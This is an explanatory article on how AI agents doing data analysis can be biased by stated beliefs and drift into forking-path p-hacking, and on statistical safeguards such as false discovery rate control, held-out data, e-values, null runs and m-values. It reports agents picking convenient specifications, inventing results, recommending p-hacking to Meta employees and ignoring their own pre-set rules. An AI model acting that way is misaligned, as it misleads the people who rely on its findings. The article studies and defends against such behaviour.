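The choice that mattered most was whether to measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, or as a flow, the net number arriving. Specifications that used stocks mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used flows tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using flows. Either measure is reasonable, so a reader who saw only the final report would have no reason to object to the choice.

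The traces also show two agents that ran almost identical simple regressions and got small negative estimates, but treated them differently. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for differences between countries.

That objection is sound, and many statisticians would have raised it. Across all the logged analyses, the adjustment made positive estimates slightly less common, so it wasn't just a way to get the desired answer. The bias seems to lie in when the agent looked for flaws. It did so when it got a result it didn't expect, whereas the other agent accepted much the same result.

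The full set of logged analyses gives a more balanced answer than either group of agents. Of 4,392 specifications that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the typical effect was small. (With such a set, the researchers can also calculate how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run, which they call its m-value.)

### What the reviewers could not see

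Another AI model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 final reports and passed 137, or 86%. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 sampled reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of these, or 78%. Reports from both sides passed at similar rates.

The 86% applies to corrected work, because another agent had checked each analysis before the review and repaired its method of calculating uncertainty where necessary. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The AI's verdict matched the human majority in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. Two reviewers passing reports at random, one at a rate of 86% and the other at 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time, so the match is no better than chance.

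But a more consistent reviewer would have had the same difficulty. Each reviewer had to say whether one specification contained a major error, and saw only the question, a description of the data and a summary of that specification, without the other 99. An analysis with no errors can still be the one that an agent picked because it fitted a belief.

### Telling an agent what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared stating an expectation with asking outright for supporting evidence. They ran agents 4,946 times on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents used four language models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers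 fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate.

The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two asked the agent to look for support, one much more forcefully than the other.

Agents given the most forceful prompt declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for AI assistance. The difference between "plausible" and "implausible" was modest by comparison.

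A separate AI auditor read the transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of them (67%). It rejected 21–23% of runs with the sceptical, neutral and favourable prompts, and more than half of those with the two prompts that asked for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them.

The auditor evidently detected some selective searching that a final report would not have shown. But it read the whole conversation, which may have included the request to find support, so this was probably easier than auditing an agent with an unstated bias. It also had many ordinary failures to catch. In pilot runs, some agents had reported invented results, and others had recalled the published answer about referees instead of analysing the data.

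### Why did stated beliefs matter in one study and not in others?

A third study sharpens the disagreement, because it used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues and found almost no effect of a stated belief. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then ran them again with a prompt that began by giving the agent a strong belief that immigration reduces support for social policies.

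The belief affected which countries and statistical models the agents used, but their average estimates hardly changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, differences that chance could easily explain.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt contained | A strong belief, with a reminder in every round | A description of the hypothesis as plausible or implausible | A strong belief, stated once |
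| The agent's task | Fit 100 specifications in ten rounds, then choose one | Estimate a quantity fixed in advance | Write a plan, fit as many specifications as it liked, give a verdict |
| What the researchers compared | Opposing beliefs, using the chosen result | Opposing expectations, using verdicts and p-values | A belief and no belief, using the average of all estimates and the verdicts |
| Effect of the stated belief | Large | Modest | None detected |

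The subject and the data can't explain the difference, since two of the three studies share them. Fixing the quantity in advance doesn't seem to explain it either, because Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with a fixed quantity and still found a similar gap.

The structure of the task is a more likely explanation. Their agents had to revise their approach nine times, with a reminder of their belief each time, and then reduce 100 results to one. In the first round, before any of this, their beliefs made almost no difference either. A belief has far fewer chances to influence an agent that plans its analysis once and reports everything it ran.

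The measurements also differ. An average over every specification in a run leaves out the final choice, one of the two places where the belief had an effect. Comparing a belief with no belief should give a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs. The agents in the third study also used newer models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which may be harder to sway.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately. Rerunning the ten-round experiment without the reminders, or with only three rounds, would show how much of the gap remains. If the number of rounds matters most, long loops would be more vulnerable than the single analyses used in most tests of bias.

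### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also provide the best evidence that agents vary in their choices and don't produce whatever numbers they like. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 specifications per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' specifications exactly matched a human one. Yet most of the estimates from all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the verdicts were similar. The agents supported the hypothesis in 10% and 15% of runs, as did 11% of the human teams.

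The agents' estimates changed little when the researchers told them to favour results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's share of significantly negative estimates rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance, but it supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex supported it in 5 runs, up from 3.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to plans that didn't state beforehand what would count as support. Such a rule could require, for example, that at least four of six estimates be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, up from nine.

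Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight plans that contained a rule must also have ended in support. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 plans with a rule did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two, so the agent appears to have written some rules and then not used them. For a rule in the plan to help, a person or program has to apply it to the results.

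This result comes from one agent and one question, but it matters for anyone who checks an agent by examining its estimates, because they would have found almost nothing wrong with these runs.

Models often decline open requests to manipulate an analysis, but these refusals are not fully reliable.

### Harsh criticism can mislead too

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tested whether it is safer to tell an agent to be as sceptical as possible. They gave a language model summaries of four invented studies. One had a real effect, one had an apparent effect that came from another variable, one was large enough to show that there was no effect, and one was too small to settle the question. They combined each summary with four kinds of instruction and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all.

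With a neutral instruction, the model described the real effect correctly in all 30 responses. When the researchers told it to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. For example, it criticized the sample size or called the effect's similarity across tasks suspicious.

With the opposite instruction, to search hard for anything significant, all 30 responses about the study that was too small were wrong. Most of them claimed too confidently that there was no effect, rather than reporting a false one. None of the 120 responses about the apparent effect that came from another variable treated it as real, whatever the instruction.

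The 97% partly measures whether the model followed instructions, because the critical prompt told it to focus only on weaknesses and not to look for positive interpretations. The result also depends on marking by another language model and on a single summary, the subject of all 30 responses in each group. Still, people write prompts like this when they want a strict reviewer, and a reviewer that doubts nearly everything can't separate real effects from false ones. In a loop, such a reviewer could lead the agent to abandon a correct explanation.

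### When agents agree

One agent's choices can mislead, so it is natural to run many agents and look for agreement. The finance project #fincap allows a good comparison with humans, because 164 research teams had already tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in a European stock index future. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same task to GPT-5.2 and obtained 158 sets of results.

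The AI's estimates contained fewer extremes. On five of the six hypotheses, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was narrower for the AI than for the human teams. The AI also made very similar choices across runs. For the two hypotheses whose choices the researchers published in detail, it measured change over time by fitting a trend line in every run, while only about a third of the human teams did. It did not remove or limit extreme values in any run, although about a third of the teams did.

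Agreement among the AI's results doesn't make them right. When the researchers recalculated the results using a common set of choices, the median estimate for market efficiency was a rise of 3.5% a year for the AI and a fall of 4.8% for the human teams. Someone who saw only the AI's results might mistake their narrow range for certainty, but it came largely from a shared habit.

The habit sometimes helped. Many human teams averaged daily percentage changes, which can badly distort an annual trend, and the AI avoided that. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from what people do, and accept that some departures are improvements.

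Their system was barely a loop, however. GPT-5.2 never received the trades themselves, for confidentiality reasons. It wrote code from a description of the data and revised that code only if it crashed or left results missing. So it could not explore the data, which may be one reason its choices varied so little.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents direct access to a similar kind of data, ten years of trades in a fund that follows the US stock market. These agents disagreed a good deal, though they too tried a narrower range of methods than people do. A single choice often caused the disagreement. The middle half of the estimates of annual change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation, and agents that made the same choice differed by at most a quarter of a point.

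The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents, but the disagreement remained almost unchanged. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied what those reports had done. In trial runs without strict separation, agents had found and copied one another's output.

When agents share their findings, their agreement may be weak evidence. If 16 agents read the same archive and then agree, one may have done the analysis and the other 15 repeated it. Independent runs are better evidence, but if they use the same model, they can still share its habits. Agreement between different models, or between agents and people who haven't seen each other's work, would be more persuasive.

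### Published human claims are fragile too

A person's analysis isn't necessarily a safe standard either. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a separate project, used agents to re-examine 324 finance papers. Each paper relied on a natural experiment, an event such as a new trading rule that affected some companies and not others. The typical paper involved 26 analytic choices. The agents varied the most important ones and estimated 62,409 specifications.

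On average, 68% of the defensible specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10. For each paper, an agent also identified the choices that most threatened the main claim, and in 42% of cases the authors had not discussed them.

A real effect can lose significance when an alternative specification adds noise or measures something slightly different, so these results don't show that three quarters of the papers are false. The agents also had to rebuild the data for nearly every paper, sometimes from other sources, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims they reproduced, an average of 41% of specifications were supportive. That is a fairer figure, but it still means that, on average, most of the alternatives showed no significant effect in the published direction.

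The problem of forking paths therefore predates agents, but agents make it much faster and cheaper to take many paths, whether to find the most convenient one or to map them all. In the ten-round experiment, an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try 100 specifications.

### When another comparison costs nothing

Meta has seen the effects of this ease in everyday use. The company tests product changes with A/B tests, in which one group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse these tests. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every number in the results.

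That arrangement prevents many of agents' calculation errors, but it can't prevent them from choosing the wrong thing to calculate. The people running the tests usually hope for a positive result, and in a number of sessions the agent tried to help by recommending forms of p-hacking, searching for a significant result and reporting it as if that analysis had been planned. One suggestion was to remove the days when the new version had done badly.

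A hypothetical 28-day test of a new version contains 22 different seven-day periods, so checking ten measures of success in each makes 220 comparisons. If the new version has no effect, on average 11 of them will still have a p-value below 0.05. A human analyst might have given up after an afternoon, but the agent answers each request in seconds.

Removing days is sometimes right. In another case, an employee asked the agent about a measure that looked wrong. Within ten minutes, the agent found that the system counted some activity twice on days when versions of the experiment changed over. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. The fault was visible in the source tables, so anyone could confirm it without knowing which version the fault favoured. The hospital's midnight error is similar, because the records office can confirm the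 software change regardless of how it affects the average stay.

Daley and colleagues use this distinction in their audits of finished sessions. Someone looking for a fault may search anywhere, but a decision to launch a product should depend on the measures, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the test began. The audits look for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and tests that someone extended after seeing the results. Daley and colleagues give no figures for how often these things happen or how many the audits catch.

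## How can the statistics of an open-ended search be kept honest?

Meta's teams can set their measures and success criteria before a product test because they already know the question. An open-ended agent finds its questions in the data, so nobody can set measures and criteria for them in advance. Researchers can instead correct for everything the agent tried, or test its findings again in a way the search could not influence. Both methods reject some true findings along with the false ones.

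### Counting every test

The usual target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. At a rate of 5%, about five of every 100 reported findings would be wrong. The correction for the hospital's twelve comparisons was stricter, because it was meant to prevent even one false positive.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It starts from a complete list of m tests:

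1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k a limit of k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report that finding and every one above it.

Suppose the hospital agent logs ten tests, six of them with p-values below 0.05.

| Position | P-value | Limit if the agent ran 10 tests | Limit if it ran 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
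| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.0075 |

With ten tests, the agent may report four findings instead of six. But if it ran 40 tests and logged only the best ten, the last column applies and it may report only one. The method works only if the log includes every test, even those the agent abandoned.

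The correction can remove many true findings along with the false ones. In the earlier search through 500 hypotheses, a plain threshold of 0.05 gave 40 true findings and 22.5 false ones. If those were standard z-tests and all the true effects were equally strong, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would leave about 19 true findings and one false one.

A loop also makes it unclear how many tests to correct for. The hospital agent ran only five of the 121 queries it could have reached. Correcting for five is too lenient, because different results would have led to different tests. Correcting for all 121 would be safe, but each test would then need a p-value below about 0.0004, and nobody can list every query that a language model might have run. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because earlier results from the same data influence which analysis comes next.

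The Benjamini–Hochberg method also needs every p-value before it can accept any finding, whereas an agent has to decide as it goes. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method called LORD that sets the limit for each test before its p-value is known. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. Every test spends some of it, and every discovery earns some back:

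Limit for test t = γₜ × W + (α − W) × (the sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

Here α is the target rate, W is the starting budget, s is the position of an earlier discovery, and the weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on shrink over time and add up to 1. With α = 0.05 and W = 0.005, Sargsyan gives this illustration:

| Test | P-value | Limit | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
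| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No |

The limit rises just after a discovery and then falls again. Test 2's p-value is below 0.05 but far above its limit. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, this method kept the false discovery rate near 1%, compared with 41% when every hypothesis was tested at 0.05. The target was 5%, so the method was stricter than necessary and probably missed some true effects.

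Sargsyan wrote the software so that an agent can't run a test without updating the budget, and produced a computer-checked proof of the underlying theorem. The proof requires each new p-value to be independent of past decisions. An agent that keeps querying the same 20,000 hospital stays breaks this condition, since it may choose test 6 because of something it saw in those rows during test 5. LORD allows for an unknown number of tests but doesn't correct for reused data, so Sargsyan's design also gives each hypothesis its own set of unseen rows.

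### Keeping some data back

Held-out data are data that the agent can't see during its search and that are used only to test what it found. Suppose each of the 62.5 findings from the 500 hypotheses is retested once on held-out data, again at 0.05 and with 80% power. About 32 of the 40 true findings and about 1.1 of the 22.5 false ones pass, so the false share drops from 36% to about 3%. Nobody has to know how many tests the agent ran, because the search had no access to the held-out data.

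That calculation assumes a second dataset as large as the first. If the hospital has to split its existing table instead, tests with 80% power on the whole table have about 51% on each half. The search then finds about 25 of the 50 true effects, and the retest keeps 13 of those. The Benjamini–Hochberg method kept 19 when applied to the whole table. Splitting is still the better choice when nobody can count the tests, but otherwise it wastes data.

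The held-out data also has to be physically inaccessible to the agent. Telling the agent not to open a file is weak protection, and so is giving its code only the search data, since the code could still open any file whose name it guessed. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox in which the held-out file doesn't exist. In an adversarial test, code inside the sandbox could not read the file even with its exact path. A fixed program, which the agent can't edit, runs the final test.

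The sandbox can't hide data that the agent can obtain elsewhere. Sargsyan's example uses a public wine dataset that comes with a common software library. At the time of publication, the sandbox was still separate from the main system, whose case studies relied on the weaker protection.

Retesting a finding on held-out rows guards against chance patterns, but not against errors present in both halves of the data. A finding produced by the midnight error would pass every retest on held-out stays.

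### How repeated looks use up the held-out data

The protection weakens as soon as the agent sees a result from the held-out data and acts on it. Suppose an agent tests 100 random rules for predicting a coin toss on 1,000 held-out rows. Each rule is right about half the time, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The agent keeps the rules that scored above 50%, reverses those that scored below, and predicts by majority vote of all 100. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on the same rows, but only half the time on new ones. If the agent had not already used those rows to adjust its rules, the chance of such a high score would be below one in a billion.

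The agent never saw the held-out rows. It learned only whether each rule scored above or below half on them, but those 100 answers were enough for it to fit the noise.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a program that limits how much an agent learns about the held-out data. The agent submits a measure that gives each row a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a rule's prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Thresholdout compares the measure's average on the search data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it tells the agent only that they match. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

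Suppose the program allows a gap of 4 percentage points between the two scores. If a rule scores 51% on the search data and 49% on the held-out data, the program only confirms the result, so the agent can't tell whether the held-out score was above or below 50%, and the voting trick fails. If a rule scores 60% on the search data and 50% on the held-out data, the program returns an answer such as 51%, from which the agent learns that it has fitted noise.

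The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out rows, provided that mismatches grow no faster than the square of the number of rows. An agent therefore uses up the held-out data mainly through findings that fail to match it. The guarantee also assumes that the rows are independent draws from one population, but repeated stays by the same patient are not independent. With few rows, the noise may obscure the answers.

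Dwork and colleagues give a simpler argument for yes-or-no answers. An agent that has received ten of them can have followed at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the next test needs a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This correction depends on how much the agent has learned rather than on every question it might have asked. The number of possible paths doubles with each answer, so a hospital should let its agent query the held-out data very few times.

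### Adding up evidence with e-values

An agent often tests one hypothesis in several ways and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this, because each extra test raises the chance of a false positive.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like a bet against the "no effect" hypothesis that starts with one dollar. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence against it. A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

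e = 1/(2√p)

The average of this formula over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1, as the definition requires. The agent multiplies the e-values from successive tests and may stop as soon as the product reaches 20. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however many tests the agent runs.

| Test | P-value | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
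| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 24.7 |

Tests 3 and 4 would not be significant at the usual threshold, but here they raise the product above 20. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and so reduces the product. The drawback of this flexibility is that a test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself.

POPPER is an agent built on this method and named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its claims. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave it general claims, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. One language model works out a measurable consequence of the claim and designs a test for it. Another model checks whether the test is relevant,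 and a coding agent runs it.

For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third failed to run, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The published total of 30.78 matches these results only if the failed test also halved the product, which is a cautious way to treat a failure. POPPER used a 10% error level, so a product of 10 was enough.

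Three conditions must hold for the error rate to be right:

- If the general claim is false, every null hypothesis that the agent tests must be true. An irrelevant test can succeed for reasons unrelated to the claim.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. The agent can't choose a test by looking at the data it will use.
- The decision to stop must depend only on results so far.

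To meet the second condition, POPPER's designer is given the names and descriptions of tables and columns, along with earlier results, but none of the unused data. The hospital agent couldn't run four versions of the infusion test on the same 284 short stays and multiply the results, because the four tests would largely repeat the same evidence. It could instead run one test on each new month of stays.

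Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on data whose columns they had shuffled, so that every claim was false. They used 86 published findings from six fields and a set of claims about genes and interleukin-2. The target error rate was 10%.

| Method | False claims accepted: published findings | False claims accepted: genes | True claims accepted: published findings | True claims accepted: genes |
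|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| An older way of combining p-values (Fisher's) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| A general coding agent | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

POPPER stayed close to its target and still accepted more than half of the true claims. Nine computational biologists achieved similar rates on the gene claims, but POPPER was about ten times faster. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

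The formula protects against errors only when its conditions are met. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false gene claims. The formula was the same, so the weaker model must have supplied irrelevant tests or invalid p-values. Even in the standard version, misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36% of failures.

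E-values can also control the false discovery rate across many hypotheses. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, the agent may report the k findings with the largest e-values if each is at least K/(kα). For 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while four findings need at least 50 each. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg method, this procedure controls the rate however the tests depend on one another.

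In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the e-value rule on agents that search for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Without correction, roughly 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the agent's search strategy. The e-value rule brought this share close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries.

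Part of that loss came from having to fix K beforehand, since a high guess makes the threshold stricter for every finding. The researchers' method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. In exchange, its standard version limits how often the agent can return to a hypothesis and shows it only a rough band for each e-value when the agent is choosing what to test next. DISCO made more true discoveries at the same target. But these agents could always get fresh data by prompting the model under study again, whereas a hospital can't get more patients on request.

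### Running the whole loop on shuffled data

A null run doesn't need valid p-values, as all these methods do, or a log, as most of them do. An analyst destroys the real associations in the data, runs the complete agent on the altered data, and sees what it reports. Anything that can produce a false finding in the real run, including glances at plots and unlogged choices, can also produce one in the null run.

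Suppose the hospital's agent reports 40 findings on the real table and an average of 15 on shuffled copies. Then about 15 of the 40, or 38%, could be false. The hospital can also compare the strongest finding from each run. If b of r runs on shuffled copies produce a finding at least as strong as the real run's best, the p-value for the whole search is (b + 1)/(r + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffled runs. A run of 100 specifications cost $1.68 in the experiment with opposing beliefs, and at that price 19 runs would cost about $32.

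Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared an agent's answers on real and shuffled versions of 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, analysed each version 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that should not affect a good analyst, for example by renaming columns or telling the agent that they expected a particular answer.

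They then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check tests whether the answers on real and shuffled data differ, by measuring the area that the two distributions share. This overlap ranges from 0 for no shared area to 1 for identical distributions, and a dataset passes if it is below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on class sizes in California schools, had a high enough average but too much overlap. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending, but its overlap was 0.28, against 0.10 for mortgages. The agent's "yes" about schools was therefore too similar to its answers to noise.

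Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was already "no". But the agent answered "yes" in at least some runs on every dataset, so relying on one run is dangerous.

When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the smallest p-value. Asking for confidence estimates didn't help much. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, but on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results.

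The result of a null run depends on how the data are shuffled. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column separately, which in the hospital data would put 90-year-old men on the maternity ward. An agent might recognise such a table as nonsense and be more careful than with real data. Shuffling only the lengths of stay would keep the patient records believable, but would test only claims about length of stay.

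An effect can also be real but too small to matter, so the researchers repeated the comparison with data in which the variables explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. Two of the five datasets that had passed, on mortgages and on football referees, no longer passed.

Most verdicts settled within five runs, but the three closest cases needed far more. An agent that takes eight hours to test 500 hypotheses would need more than six days to do even 19 null runs one after another.

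### How unusual is the reported analysis?

A null run shows what an agent finds in noise. The m-value applies to the real data and asks how unusual the reported result is among the results of other defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues, who introduced it, define it as:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result this low or lower) and (share with a result this high or higher)

A p-value is based on hypothetical new data analyzed in the same way, whereas an m-value is based on the same data analyzed in different ways. A finding with a p-value of 0.001 and an m-value of 0.5 is typical of what other analysts would get. If the m-value were 0.02 instead, the finding would depend on unusual analysis choices.

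Calculating the m-value requires a large sample of defensible analyses, which Miao and colleagues produce with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they pooled the specifications from the 40 agents with opposing beliefs and from 20 more agents with neither belief. The agents varied seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed an AI review.

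One human team had reported a strong negative effect, with a z-score of −12.2. That result had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 66 of the 4,392 specifications gave a z-score at least as low. The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same survey could produce a significant effect in either direction.

The researchers calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these had been typical draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' and 17% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

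Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also reflect different habits, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical models that the agents never tried. The 897 analyses are also not independent, because each team contributed about 21 on average.

The collection cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question and data. When the researchers rebuilt it with a different agent and model, the two versions agreed in 93% of cases on whether a human analysis was in the extreme 5%.

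### Who decides which analyses are plausible?

An m-value depends on the collection of specifications used to calculate it. In the immigration study, people selected the seven kinds of choice and the agents' mix of beliefs, and an AI reviewer decided which specifications to keep. Two thirds of the agents had a strong belief about immigration. A collection made only by neutral agents might have had fewer extreme results and given the human teams lower m-values.

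A popular analysis isn't necessarily a good one. If most agents left the hospital's midnight discharges uncorrected, the one analyst who corrected them could get a very low m-value even though the correction was right. The m-value can help a reader find the choices behind an unusual result, but somebody still has to judge those choices.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) try to avoid relying on a list of choices that people write in advance. Their system starts from finished analyses and uses language models to extract each decision from the code. It merges decisions that differ only in wording into "options", then groups options into a fork if a competent analyst could use only one of them in the same script. When the evidence leaves a grouping unclear, a person decides.

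The researchers applied the method to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses of red cards in football and 19 human analyses of the same question. It extracted 3,946 decisions and sorted them into 777 options at 317 forks. Only 17 forks were both common and contested. The way analysts estimated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of a result, was most strongly associated with the final verdict.

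A fixed list would have missed much of this. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 categories, and a third of the items fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues also found that 7–9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so a reviewer who read only reports would have missed them. That figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading.

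ForkSCOPE maps analysts' choices but doesn't compute an m-value. It could improve the collection behind an m-value by showing which forks a preset list leaves out. However, it records what analysts did and can't establish that they were right to do it. Its display shows how strongly a fork is associated with the result but hides the direction in which each option pushes the result, to keep reviewers from favouring a convenient answer.

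The map cost $804, about eight times as much as the immigration collection. Repeatedly grouping the same options gave between 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses came out the same in two separate builds. The researchers have not yet tested whether the map helps people judge an analysis.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

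Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the full analysis plan before the data exist. This is straightforward for the hospital, which records 1,000 new stays every month. It is harder when a language model does the measuring, for example by reading discharge notes and classifying the reason for each delay. A researcher can try many prompts on the same notes and report the one that gives the desired result.

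Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest waiting for a new LLM to measure with instead of waiting for new data. The researcher chooses the prompt and settings using current models, then preregisters them with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The final analysis must use the first eligible model released afterwards, so the researcher can't tune the prompt on it beforehand.

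The researchers tested the idea on two questions whose answers they knew. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they took the answer to be none. The second was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the answer was about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

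The manipulation failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

The 73% failure rate in the diary result doesn't show that manipulations are specific to one model, because many of them may have worked by chance. With only 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A manipulation that had worked by luck would therefore fail on the next attempt about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%.

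The commitment matters more than the new model, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 combinations. A researcher who waited for a new model and then searched again would probably have succeeded. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days from a randomly chosen date to the next release. In a simulation where the diaries contained real effects, Thomas and colleagues found that switching to the next model detected those effects about as often as measuring again with the same model.

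The method protects only the part of a study in which a language model takes the measurements. If an agent finds a chance pattern in the hospital's table, a newer model running the same preregistered analysis on the same table will find it too.

### Choosing a method

With little data, such as 300 patients with a rare disease, splitting the table would leave both halves too small to detect much. It is better to search all of it, log every test and control the false discovery rate. Null runs are especially useful here because they take computing time but don't require holding out any patients, and they also account for choices that were not logged.

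When measurements are expensive, as in a laboratory, e-values let the agent stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, or run another test without invalidating the earlier ones. This works only if each test uses new measurements or otherwise meets the conditions for multiplying e-values.

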